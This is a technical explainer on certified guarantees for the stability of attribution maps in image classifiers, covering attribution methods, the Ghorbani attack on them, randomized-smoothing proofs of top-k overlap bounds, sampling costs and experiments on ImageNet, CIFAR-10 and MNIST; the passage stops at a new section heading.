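# Certified bounds on how far attribution maps can change under input perturbation

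## Attribution maps, the attacks on them and what a guarantee states

An attribution map is a vector of importance scores, one for each input feature of a machine-learning model, computed for one input and one output. In an image classifier the features are pixels, and the map is usually shown as a heatmap over the picture. People use these maps to see which features a prediction relied on, and sometimes build further work on them. For example, *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) cites medical research that used maps to highlight signs of retinal disease in photographs of the eye. Researchers have known since 2017 that a change to the input too small for a person to notice can change the map substantially while the prediction stays the same. A certificate is a proven limit on how much the map can change under any perturbation in a stated set.

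### Four attribution methods

Let $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ be the input and $f(x)$ the model's score for one class, usually taken before softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The simplest of the four methods is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, $f(x)=w^\top x+b$, where the size of the weight $w_i$ plainly shows how much feature $i$ matters. A deep network is not linear, but its first-order Taylor expansion around a given input is, and the weights of that expansion are the partial derivatives. The score is therefore

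$$g_i(x)=\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

For colour images, each pixel's score was the largest value over the three colour channels. A single backward pass through the network gives the whole map.

The gradient reflects only the slope at the input itself. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$. This function climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. Their alternative, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ (a black image, say) to $x$:

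$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The scores sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. In the example, the slope is 1 on half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the other half, so the score is $2\times\tfrac12=1$. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calls approximate the integral.

SmoothGrad deals with a different defect. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, noticed that partial derivatives can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical, and averaged them over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

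$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f(x+\epsilon_j)}{\partial x_i},\qquad \epsilon_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well and saw little change beyond 50 samples. They wanted a cleaner picture rather than a defence, but averaging can also make the gradient less sensitive to small input changes, as the one-feature function above shows. With unlimited samples, its smoothed gradient is $\Phi((1-x)/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. When $x$ moves across the kink from 0.99 to 1.01, the plain gradient drops from 1 to 0, while the smoothed gradient with $\sigma=1$ drops only from 0.504 to 0.496.

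Shapley values come from cooperative game theory and need no gradients. Write $f_S$ for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and $F$ for the set of all $d$ features. Then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f_{S\cup\{i\}}-f_S\big],$$

which is the change that feature $i$ makes on arrival, averaged over every order in which the features could arrive. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that among additive explanations only these scores have three properties together. The scores and a constant sum to the output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes in a way that keeps or raises its contribution. The trouble lies in $f_S$. Most models cannot take an input with holes in it, so something has to fill them. Lundberg and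 Lee use the expected output given the features that are present, which they approximate, for instance by treating features as independent. The number of subsets also doubles with each added feature, so large inputs force sampling.

These methods can disagree about the same prediction of the same model. For $f(x)=\min(x_1,x_2)$, baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first feature, while Shapley values split it evenly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two maps of the same prediction was below 0.5. A certificate limits how far one chosen map can move, but it does not show which map is right.

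### The attack of Ghorbani, Abid and Zou

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, turned the instability into an optimisation problem. The AAAI conference published the paper by Ghorbani and colleagues in July 2019. The network's weights stay fixed, and so must the predicted label. Only the pixels change, each by at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(g(x),\,g(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\;\; \text{same predicted label},$$

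where $D$ measures how different two maps are. The search takes 300 small steps. At each one it nudges every pixel up or down, whichever increases $D$, and clips the result back into the permitted range. One variant lowers the scores of the $k$ pixels that ranked highest at the start; another pushes the map's centre of mass away from where it was. Of all the images along the way, the attack keeps the one with the largest $D$ that still has the original label.

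Ghorbani and colleagues ran this on 512 correctly classified ImageNet pictures with a pretrained network, SqueezeNet, and three attribution methods: the input gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through the layers. They first shifted each pixel at random by plus or minus 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, without searching for the most damaging change. For all three methods, the maps before and after the shift shared on average less than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scored pixels. Two unrelated maps of a 224 × 224 image would share about 2%, so much of the map survived, and they also report that random noise left its overall shape largely intact.

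The directed attacks changed the maps far more, and the changes were significant even when the limit was 2 instead of 8. Integrated gradients maps changed least. For a picture of a trailer truck, a perturbation of size 8 moved the focus of the map to a cloud above the truck under every method tested. The network's confidence does not reveal the attack either. In the workshop paper by Ghorbani and colleagues, SqueezeNet labelled both versions of one picture "hay", with confidences of 66.2% and 99.6%.

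Their explanation starts from the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of $f$. To first order, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient by $H\delta$. A linear model has $H=0$, so its gradient doesn't change. For a single nonlinear unit, $f(x)=h(w^\top x)$, every gradient entry changes by the relative amount $w^\top\delta\,h''/h'$. Choosing $\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ makes $w^\top\delta$ equal to $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, which can grow with the number of features even when the length of $w$ stays fixed. This explains why attribution maps are more fragile for inputs with more features, but not why attacks can change the ranking of the features. The gradient of $h(w^\top x)$ is always a multiple of $w$, so its entries scale together and the ranking stays the same. Changing the ranking requires at least two units whose slopes shift by different amounts.

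Training a network to keep its labels under attack does not stop attacks on its attribution maps either. Levine and colleagues trained a small classifier of handwritten digits this way and then attacked its maps. The attacked maps kept 58.5% of the top quarter of features, compared with 57.3% for an ordinary network.

*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) still defines an attributional attack as a nearby input with the same predicted class and a very different map. Researchers keep finding new attacks. *eXIAA* (2025), for instance, attacks ImageNet maps by inserting high-scoring features from images of the runner-up class.

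### Why a failed attack is not a proof

If a search finds no damaging perturbation, the map may be stable or the search may be poor. The attack by Ghorbani and colleagues follows a gradient that is always zero in a ReLU network, because the slope of a ReLU is constant on either side of its kink. Without modification, the attack would return the original image, and a user could wrongly conclude that the map is perfectly stable. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLUs with softplus, a smooth approximation, when computing the steps, and the resulting images worked against the original ReLU network.

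Levine and colleagues put the relation in symbols. Let $R(x,\tilde x)$ be the similarity between the maps of $x$ and of a perturbed input $\tilde x$, and let $R^*$ be its smallest value over the whole permitted set. Finding $R^*$ exactly is a non-convex problem and, in their judgement, likely intractable for most modern classifiers. An attack exhibits one $\tilde x$, so its result can only be at or above the minimum. A certificate is a proof that the minimum is no lower than some number. Hence

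$$R^{\text{cert}}\;\le\;R^*\;\le\;R^{\text{attack}} .$$

Suppose the best known attack leaves 60% of the top features in place, and a certificate guarantees that at least 35% will stay. The worst case is then between 35% and 60%. Without the certificate, it could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

Attacks have become more thorough since 2017. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tests its method with an attack that takes 100 steps from each of three random starting points, one close to the input and two spread across the permitted set. The method's stability scores are better than the next-best method's by a factor of about 90 on average. This is good evidence of stability, but an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case change, however many restarts it uses, and a guarantee needs an upper bound.

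### The five choices behind a certificate

Two certificates with the same percentage can mean quite different things. The meaning depends on which attribution map the certificate concerns, which perturbations it covers, how it measures change, whether it holds for certain or with a stated probability, and what it assumes about the model.

The choice of map is the easiest to overlook. The base map is what an ordinary attribution method returns, and the smoothed map is its average over random noise added to the input. Most certificates concern the smoothed map, since Gaussian noise limits how fast any such average can change. The base map may still jump, as the plain gradient does at the kink in the example above, so a user who certifies one map and displays the other has no guarantee for the displayed map. Some certificates cover the base map. Levine and colleagues contrast their smoothed-map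 result with earlier work by Guang-He Lee and colleagues, which finds a radius within which the raw gradient map of a ReLU network stays exactly the same.

The allowed perturbations usually form a ball around the input, meaning every change up to a given size in some norm. The certified radius is the largest size for which the proof holds. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) instead considers attacks that modify at most $T$ features and change the label. It guarantees that at least a certain number of the modified features appear among the highest-scored ones.

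The guarantee is probabilistic because nobody can compute the smoothed map of a deep network exactly. The certifier estimates it from a finite number of noisy copies of the input, and the guarantee holds only if that sample is not misleading. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) states the guarantee with confidence $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is fixed in advance. The uncertainty comes only from the certifier's sampling. If the sample is good, the bound holds for every perturbation in the set at once, so an attacker gains nothing by trying more of them.

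Proofs differ in how much they assume about the model. Smoothing proofs assume almost nothing, treating the model and the attribution method as a black box to query. Others assume much more, such as a ReLU network or a known Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. All of them take the model as given, so none covers model manipulation, in which someone alters the network itself to make its explanations mislead.

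### Norms and the size of a perturbation

The attack above limits the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single number in the input. Many certificates limit the $\ell_2$ norm, the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt d\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

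The factor $\sqrt d$ is large for images. A standard ImageNet input has $224\times224\times3=150{,}528$ numbers, so $\sqrt d\approx388$. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a change of 8 grey levels is $8/255\approx0.031$. Changing every number by that amount gives a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $(8/255)\times388\approx12.2$. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images, $\sqrt d$ is only about 55. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019) uses the same limit of 8/255 there for its version of the attack, which corresponds to an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.7.

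Conversion in the other direction matters for reading certificates. An $\ell_2$ certificate of radius 1 covers all $\ell_\infty$ perturbations up to $1/\sqrt d$, which is about two thirds of a grey level for an ImageNet image and between four and five grey levels for a CIFAR-10 image. The same $\ell_2$ ball also contains changes that an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 excludes, such as changing one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1. Neither set contains the other, so comparing a certificate with an attack is fair only in the same norm. Levine and colleagues therefore rebuilt the Ghorbani attack for $\ell_2$ before testing their method against it.

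### Four measures of change, on one pair of maps

Papers on attacks often report rank correlations. Ghorbani and colleagues used Spearman's; *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) switched to Kendall's, which gave lower values and agreed better with what the eye sees. Certificates more often concern one of four other measures. Take two maps of five features, before and after a perturbation:

$$a=(0.8,\;0.5,\;0.3,\;0.1,\;0.1),\qquad b=(0.3,\;0.5,\;0.1,\;0.8,\;0.1).$$

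Top-k overlap is the fraction of the $k$ highest-scored features that the maps have in common. For $k=2$, the top features are 1 and 2 in $a$, and 2 and 4 in $b$, so the overlap is 1/2.

The per-pixel class is 1 for a feature in the top $k$ and 0 otherwise. Replacing the scores with these classes gives a sparsified map, which is $(1,1,0,0,0)$ for $a$ and $(0,1,0,1,0)$ for $b$. Features 2, 3 and 5 have the same class in both maps. Anani and colleagues certify each pixel's class separately and abstain, making no claim, where they cannot prove the class stable.

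*Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) uses cosine similarity, $a^\top b/(\|a\|_2\|b\|_2)$, as one of its measures. Both maps have $\ell_2$ norm 1, so their cosine similarity is the dot product, $0.24+0.25+0.03+0.08+0.01=0.61$.

Euclidean distance is $\|a-b\|_2=\sqrt{0.25+0+0.04+0.49+0}\approx0.88$.

Two more maps show how much these measures can differ. The first is $2b$, which doubles every score in $b$. The second is $c=(0.8,\,0.39,\,0.41,\,0.1,\,0.1)$, in which two middling features have swapped ranks by a small margin.

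| Measure | $a$ and $b$ | $a$ and $2b$ | $a$ and $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 overlap | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Features that keep their class | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.88 | 1.60 | 0.16 |

$c$ scores as badly as $b$ on top-2 overlap, though a person could hardly tell the heatmaps of $c$ and $a$ apart. Cosine similarity and distance separate $b$ from $c$ but do not show which features' attributions changed. Distance also depends on the scale of the scores, which most heatmaps discard.

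Each measure also has a minimum value, and a certificate that guarantees no more than that minimum is vacuous because it holds for any two maps. For maps without negative scores, cosine similarity cannot fall below 0. When $k$ is more than half of $d$, top-k overlap cannot fall below $(2k-d)/k$, so with $d=5$ features and $k=4$, a guaranteed overlap of 75% is vacuous.

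## Gaussian smoothing and the guarantee on top-k overlap

In 2019, Levine and colleagues proved the first certificate for attribution maps, a lower bound on top-k overlap. It applies to smoothed maps from any network, under perturbations of bounded $\ell_2$ norm. The proof uses the fact that the average of a bounded function over Gaussian noise cannot change quickly as the input changes, however erratic the function is.

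### How far one smoothed score can move

Let $h$ be a single entry of a base map, seen as a function of the input, with values between 0 and 1. Its smoothed version is

$$\bar h(x)=\mathbb E\,[h(x+\epsilon)],\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Suppose $\bar h(x)=p$. The lemma states that for every perturbation $\delta$,

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)\;\le\;\bar h(x+\delta)\;\le\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

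where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. In other words, $\Phi^{-1}(\bar h)$ has Lipschitz constant $1/\sigma$.

The proof adapts an argument about image classifiers by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. All we know about $h$ is that its average over a Gaussian centred at $x$ is $p$. Among all functions with that average, which one has the lowest average over a Gaussian centred at $x+\delta$? Write $\mu_x$ and $\mu_{x+\delta}$ for the two densities. Their ratio at a point $z$ is

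$$\frac{\mu_{x+\delta}(z)}{\mu_x(z)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^\top(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$. The worst function equals 1 where this ratio is lowest and 0 everywhere else. That region is a half-space,

$$S=\{z:\ \delta^\top(z-x)\le\sigma\|\delta\|_2\,\Phi^{-1}(p)\},$$

with its boundary at the place where the first Gaussian gives $S$ probability exactly $p$.

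To see that no other function does worse, let $t$ be the value of the ratio on the boundary. Inside $S$ the ratio is at most $t$, and outside it is larger. Therefore

$$\int h\,\mu_{x+\delta}-\int_S\mu_{x+\delta}=\int_{S^c}h\,\mu_{x+\delta}-\int_S(1-h)\,\mu_{x+\delta}\;\ge\;t\left(\int_{S^c}h\,\mu_x-\int_S(1-h)\,\mu_x\right)=t\,(p-p)=0 .$$

The centre of the second Gaussian is closer to the boundary of $S$ by $\|\delta\|_2$, or $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ standard deviations, so the probability of $S$ drops from $p=\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$ under the first Gaussian to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$ under the second. This is the lemma's lower bound, and the half-space on the opposite side gives the upper bound.

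Cohen and colleagues proved this for functions that return 0 or 1, including random ones. Levine and colleagues extended it to graded scores by replacing $h(x)$ with a coin that lands on 1 with probability $h(x)$, which leaves every average unchanged. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) independently found another proof in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. They hold the average at $p$ and look for the function whose smoothed version has the steepest slope. It is again a half-space, with slope $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))/\sigma$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. By the chain rule, the slope of $\Phi^{-1}(\bar h)$ is the slope of $\bar h$ divided by $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, so it is at most $1/\sigma$.

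For example, with noise of $\sigma=0.25$, a perturbation of size 0.1 is a shift of 0.4 standard deviations. A smoothed score of 0.9 has $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$, so after the perturbation it must lie between $\Phi(0.88)\approx0.811$ and $\Phi(1.68)\approx0.954$. A score of 0.5 can fall to 0.345, and one of 0.99 can fall to 0.973. Salman and colleagues also give a simpler bound, which limits the slope of $\bar h$ to $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$ everywhere and would allow all three scores to fall by 0.32.

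The base map need not be continuous for the lemma to hold, since the noise supplies all the smoothness. The score must be bounded, but the bounds need not be 0 and 1. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies the lemma to scores between any $a$ and $b$ by rescaling them to $(h-a)/(b-a)$. The lemma also covers perturbations that change the predicted label, whereas the attacks described earlier must leave the label unchanged.

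### From two scores to a guaranteed overlap

The top $k$ can only change if some feature overtakes another. Take a leader $i$ and a rival $j$, and let $\rho$ be the largest permitted $\ell_2$ size of the perturbation. On the scale of $\Phi^{-1}$ the leader can fall by at most $\rho/\sigma$ and the rival can rise by at most $\rho/\sigma$. The leader therefore stays level or ahead whenever

$$L(\bar h_i(x))\;\ge\;\bar h_j(x),\qquad\text{where}\quad L(z)=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(z)-\frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right).$$

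Levine and colleagues call $L$ the floor function. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in robustness guarantees, derives the same factor of 2 for classifiers, where the difference between two transformed scores has Lipschitz constant $2/\sigma$.

With the numbers from before, a score of 0.9 has a floor of $\Phi(1.28-0.8)\approx0.685$. A rival that starts at that floor can rise to 0.811, the lowest the leader can fall. No better test is possible from the two smoothed scores alone, because two base scores in the form of opposite half-spaces reach both limits under the same perturbation. Levine and colleagues found their bound significantly tighter than an older one by Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues, who had used differential privacy to certify classifiers.

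Solving the test for $\rho$ gives a certified radius for the pair,

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i(x))-\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_j(x))\Big).$$

For scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the certified radius is about 0.129. Cohen and colleagues give the same formula for a classifier, using the probabilities of the two most likely classes instead of the scores.

Next comes the step from pairs to the whole top $k$. Let $\bar h_{[i]}$ be the $i$-th largest smoothed score. The certificate of Levine and colleagues is the largest $i\le k$ for which

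$$L(\bar h_{[i]}(x))\;\ge\;\bar h_{[2k-i]}(x),$$

and their theorem states that at least that many of the top $k$ features will remain in the top $k$.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some perturbation fewer than $i$ of the original top $k$ features remain in the top $k$. Then at least $k-i+1$ new features have entered. All of them come from below rank $k$, so the lowest had an original rank of at least $k+(k-i+1)=2k-i+1$. By the test, each of the original top $i$ features still scores at least as high as this new feature. Since the new feature is in the top $k$, all of the original top $i$ must be there too (ties aside), which contradicts the assumption.

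This argument only needs a comparison with rank $2k-i+1$. The published test compares with rank $2k-i$, so it is valid but one rank too strict. At $i=k$, the published test compares the $k$-th score with itself. Since the floor of a score is below the score, the test fails, and it can never certify that the whole top $k$ stays in place. With the corrected rank, the comparison at $i=k$ is between the last feature inside the top $k$ and the first one outside.

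An example with six features shows both versions. Let the smoothed scores be 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10, with $k=3$ and $\sigma=0.25$.

| $i$ | $i$-th score | Floor at $\rho=0.1$ | Floor at $\rho=0.2$ | Rival at rank $2k-i+1$ | Rival at rank $2k-i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.801 | 0.518 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.727 | 0.423 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.685 | 0.375 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

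At $\rho=0.1$ every floor is above its rival at rank $2k-i+1$, so all three top features stay, while the published test certifies only two. At $\rho=0.2$ this comparison certifies two features and the published test certifies one. The gap never exceeds one feature, because the floors fall and the rivals' scores rise as $i$ grows. A gap of one makes no practical difference in an ImageNet map with tens of thousands of top features, but it could matter for a table of patient data with ten columns.

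The certificate gives the number of top-k features guaranteed to stay, but not which ones. At $\rho=0.2$ in the example, two of the top three are certain to remain, but the highest-scored feature could still drop out. Its score can fall from 0.95 to 0.801 while the fourth feature's rises from 0.60 to 0.854, and the second and third may both stay above 0.801. Anani and colleagues object that certificates of this kind are too coarse because they give only a single number per image.

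### What finite sampling costs

The certifier estimates $\bar h$ by averaging the base maps of $q$ noisy copies of the input. Levine and colleagues bound the error of this average with Hoeffding's inequality. For $q$ independent values between 0 and 1, the sample average misses the true average by $c$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2qc^2}$. A map has $d$ scores, so the probability that any of them misses by that much is at most $2d\,e^{-2qc^2}$. Setting this equal to $\alpha$, the risk one is willing to take, gives

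$$c=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2d/\alpha)}{2q}} .$$

The leader's true score may be lower than its estimate by $c$, and the rival's may be higher by $c$, so the correction enters the floor twice:

$$\hat L(z)=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(z-c)-\frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right)-c .$$

On ImageNet, the map here has one score per input value, so $d=150{,}528$. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in the picture beyond 50 samples. With that many samples and $\alpha=0.05$, $c\approx0.395$, so even for a negligible perturbation the floor is no higher than $z-0.79$. A feature with the maximum score of 1 could be certified only against rivals below 0.21, and a feature with a score under 0.79 could not be certified against any rival.

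Levine and colleagues therefore used $q=2^{13}=8{,}192$ samples, which brings $c$ down to 0.031. In the running example, the floor of a score of 0.9 becomes 0.595 instead of 0.685. Halving $c$ takes four times as many samples. The size of the input matters much less, because $d$ appears only inside a logarithm. A CIFAR-10 image has a forty-ninth as many numbers, and $c$ is still 0.027. Most of the computation is in the network, since one map takes 8,192 backward passes, while the plain gradient takes one.

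Hoeffding's inequality gives the same $c$ whatever the score is, which makes the margin larger than necessary if every sample is a 0 or a 1, as in the sparsified maps below. The number of ones then follows a binomial distribution, which has exact confidence intervals. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that a randomized version of the standard one, the Clopper–Pearson interval, covers the true value with exactly the stated probability, so every other binomial interval is more conservative. By a normal approximation, a score of 0.9 estimated from 8,192 samples would need a margin of about 0.017 at the same overall confidence. A score of 0.5 would need about 0.028, which is hardly better than Hoeffding's margin.

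The guarantee compares the estimated map at the original input with the exact smoothed map at the perturbed input. Estimating the map at the perturbed input as well adds a second sampling error, which $c$ does not cover.

### Why plain SmoothGrad gives almost nothing

The lemma does not apply to SmoothGrad as Smilkov and colleagues defined it, because that method averages signed gradients, which have no fixed range. Levine and colleagues defined a variant, scaled SmoothGrad, that takes the absolute values in each noisy copy's map and divides them by the largest before averaging, so that every score lies between 0 and 1. On ImageNet, its certificates were vacuous even with 8,192 samples.

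The cause is the division by the largest entry. Smilkov and colleagues had already noticed that a few pixels have far higher gradients than the rest and that, without correction, a heatmap may come out almost entirely black. They capped the values at the 99th percentile for display. The same outliers weaken a certificate, because dividing by the largest leaves nearly all other scores close to zero, and a score must be at least $2c\approx0.062$ for its floor to be positive.

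Unlimited sampling would not remove the problem either. With $\rho=0.03$ and $\sigma=0.2$, $2\rho/\sigma$ is 0.3, and a score of 0.05 has a floor of 0.026 even when $c=0$. The lemma allows large relative changes near zero, so a feature there needs about twice another's score to be guaranteed to stay ahead of it. Another version of SmoothGrad squares the gradients, which spreads the scores still further apart and pushes more of them towards zero. The best overlap that Levine and colleagues certified for that version was 0.00023, or about 7 of the 30,106 features in the top fifth.

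### Sparsified SmoothGrad and its relaxed form

Their remedy was to discard the sizes of the gradients before averaging. They chose a fraction $\tau$ and sparsified the map for each noisy copy by setting its $\tau d$ largest entries to 1 and the rest to 0. Sparsified SmoothGrad is the average of these maps, so a feature's smoothed score is the share of noisy copies in which it ranks in the top $\tau d$.

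Suppose one feature has a scaled gradient of about 0.05 in every noisy copy and always makes the top $\tau d$, while another has about 0.02 and never does. Scaled SmoothGrad gives them scores of 0.05 and 0.02, which are too close together and too near zero for any guarantee. Sparsified SmoothGrad gives them scores of 1 and 0. With 8,192 samples, $\rho=0.03$ and $\sigma=0.2$, the lower bound for a score of 1 is 0.91, so no feature that makes the top $\tau d$ in less than 91% of the copies can overtake the first.

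The remedy discards the difference between a huge gradient and one that barely ranks high enough to count. Levine and colleagues argue that this loss matters little, since people nearly always view these maps after normalisation and often with the highest values clipped. The remedy also depends on the rankings being fairly stable under noise. If different features ranked highest in every noisy copy, all scores would drift towards $\tau$ and the certificate would fail again.

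The method also allows a guarantee for a single feature, which the overlap certificate does not give. If a feature's median rank over the noisy copies is within the top $\tau d$, it scores 1 in at least half of them, so its estimated score is at least $1/2$. The scores of all features add up to $\tau d$, because each copy hands out exactly that many ones. Hence fewer than $\tau d/\hat L(1/2)$ features can have a score above $\hat L(1/2)$, and only those could overtake it. After any permitted perturbation, the feature's rank is at most

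$$\frac{\lceil\tau d\rceil}{\hat L(1/2)} .$$

With a tiny perturbation and unlimited samples, $\hat L(1/2)$ approaches $1/2$, so the rank can at most double. This suggests setting $\tau=k/(2d)$ for the top $k$. In the realistic case above, $\hat L(1/2)\approx0.32$, so the rank can roughly triple. To be guaranteed to stay in the top 20%, a feature would need a median rank within the top 6.4%, with $\tau$ set to match.

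A map of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, which makes it hard to attack by gradient steps or use in training. The relaxed version keeps some graded scores. It clips the top fraction $\gamma$ of entries to 1, sets everything outside the top $\tau$ to 0, and divides the entries in between by the smallest original value among the clipped entries. With $\gamma=0$ (no clipping), the certificates were again nearly vacuous. With $\gamma=0.01$, they were almost as good as for the fully sparsified map.

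That comparison indicates that letting a few outliers set the scale ruins the certificate, while graded scores themselves do it little harm. Clipping 1% of the entries is the same 99th-percentile cap that Smilkov and colleagues used to make heatmaps legible.

### Certificates on ImageNet

Levine and colleagues computed their ImageNet certificates in 2019 for 64 validation images and a pretrained ResNet-50 image classifier. They set $k=0.2d$, the top fifth of the scores, and $\rho=0.03$ with pixel values from 0 to 1. For each setting, they plotted the certified overlap that 60% of the images reached or exceeded. Sparsified SmoothGrad had non-vacuous certificates at this scale, and they judged its heatmaps similar in quality to SmoothGrad's.

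The radius is small. A perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 0.03 can change 58 of the 150,528 colour values by one grey level each, and the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues were hundreds of times larger. At $\sigma=0.2$, the noise has a typical length of $0.2\times388\approx78$, about 2,600 times that of the perturbation. Cohen and colleagues observed the same imbalance in classifiers and describe the noise as drowning out the perturbation.

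A larger $\sigma$ would raise the certified radius if the smoothed scores stayed the same, but more noise also destroys more of the image. The ordinary accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers was 67% at $\sigma=0.25$, 57% at $\sigma=0.5$ and 44% at $\sigma=1$. For attribution maps, a further concern is that Levine and colleagues used a standard pretrained ResNet-50, so the smoothed map averages its gradients over noisy images unlike those it was trained on. The certificate guarantees that this average is stable, but not that it explains the prediction for the clean image well.

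### Attacks on CIFAR-10 and the looseness of the bound

Levine and colleagues tested the maps empirically by attacking them on 144 CIFAR-10 images with ResNet-18, a smaller network, and measuring the overlap of the top quarter of the scores. They attacked the relaxed version, with $\gamma=0.01$ and $\tau=0.1$, because the attack needs gradients. Each attack took 20 steps from each of up to five random starting points and shortened any step that would have changed the predicted label.

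Under attack on CIFAR-10, the relaxed maps were significantly more robust than those of SmoothGrad, and about as robust as those of the version with squared gradients at the same number of samples. The relaxed method was designed to be certifiable, whereas the squared version had practically no certified overlap on ImageNet. The datasets differ, so these results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that a vacuous certificate can reflect the limits of the proof more than the fragility of the map.

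Levine and colleagues say the certificate appears to be loose for the large perturbations in this experiment. Some of the gap may be due to the attack, which ran on a separately trained version of the network with smooth activations. It also used only 512 noisy copies of the input, while the maps it was attacking were averaged over 8,192. A better attack might have found a lower overlap. The rest of the gap is probably due to the proof, which allows every feature to behave like the worst possible half-space. There is no reason to expect real gradients to do this for thousands of features at once.

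A later experiment shows a similar gap between the guarantee and the measured overlap at small sample sizes. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) offers another way to obtain a top-k guarantee and uses Sparsified SmoothGrad as its baseline. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 8/256 on photographs from the VOC2007 collection, Sparsified SmoothGrad kept 47.67% of its top features with 15 noisy copies and 56.99% with 30. By the formula above, 15 samples on an ImageNet-sized input give $c\approx0.72$, so even a perfect score has a negative lower bound and the certificate guarantees nothing.

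### Training on MNIST

The remaining experiments compare the two MNIST handwritten-digit classifiers mentioned earlier, one trained ordinarily and one trained to keep its labels under attack. The perturbation had an $\ell_2$ norm of 10 standard deviations of pixel intensity, or about 0.36 standard deviations per pixel if spread evenly over the 784 pixels. Two unrelated maps would share 25% of their top quarter, so the overlaps of 57.3% and 58.5% were well above chance.

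Levine and colleagues then trained against attacks on the maps themselves. Their loss function adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

$$\ell_{\text{cls}}(x,y)+\lambda\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|_2^2 ,$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $\tilde x$ is a perturbed input that the attack finds afresh for each batch, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Under the same attack, the overlap rose above 80%, and even a very large $\lambda$ cost only a little classification accuracy. This beats the ordinary network's result by more than 20 percentage points and needs no noisy copies when the map is computed. But, as the authors note, it comes without a certificate.

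## Guarantees from Rényi differential privacy

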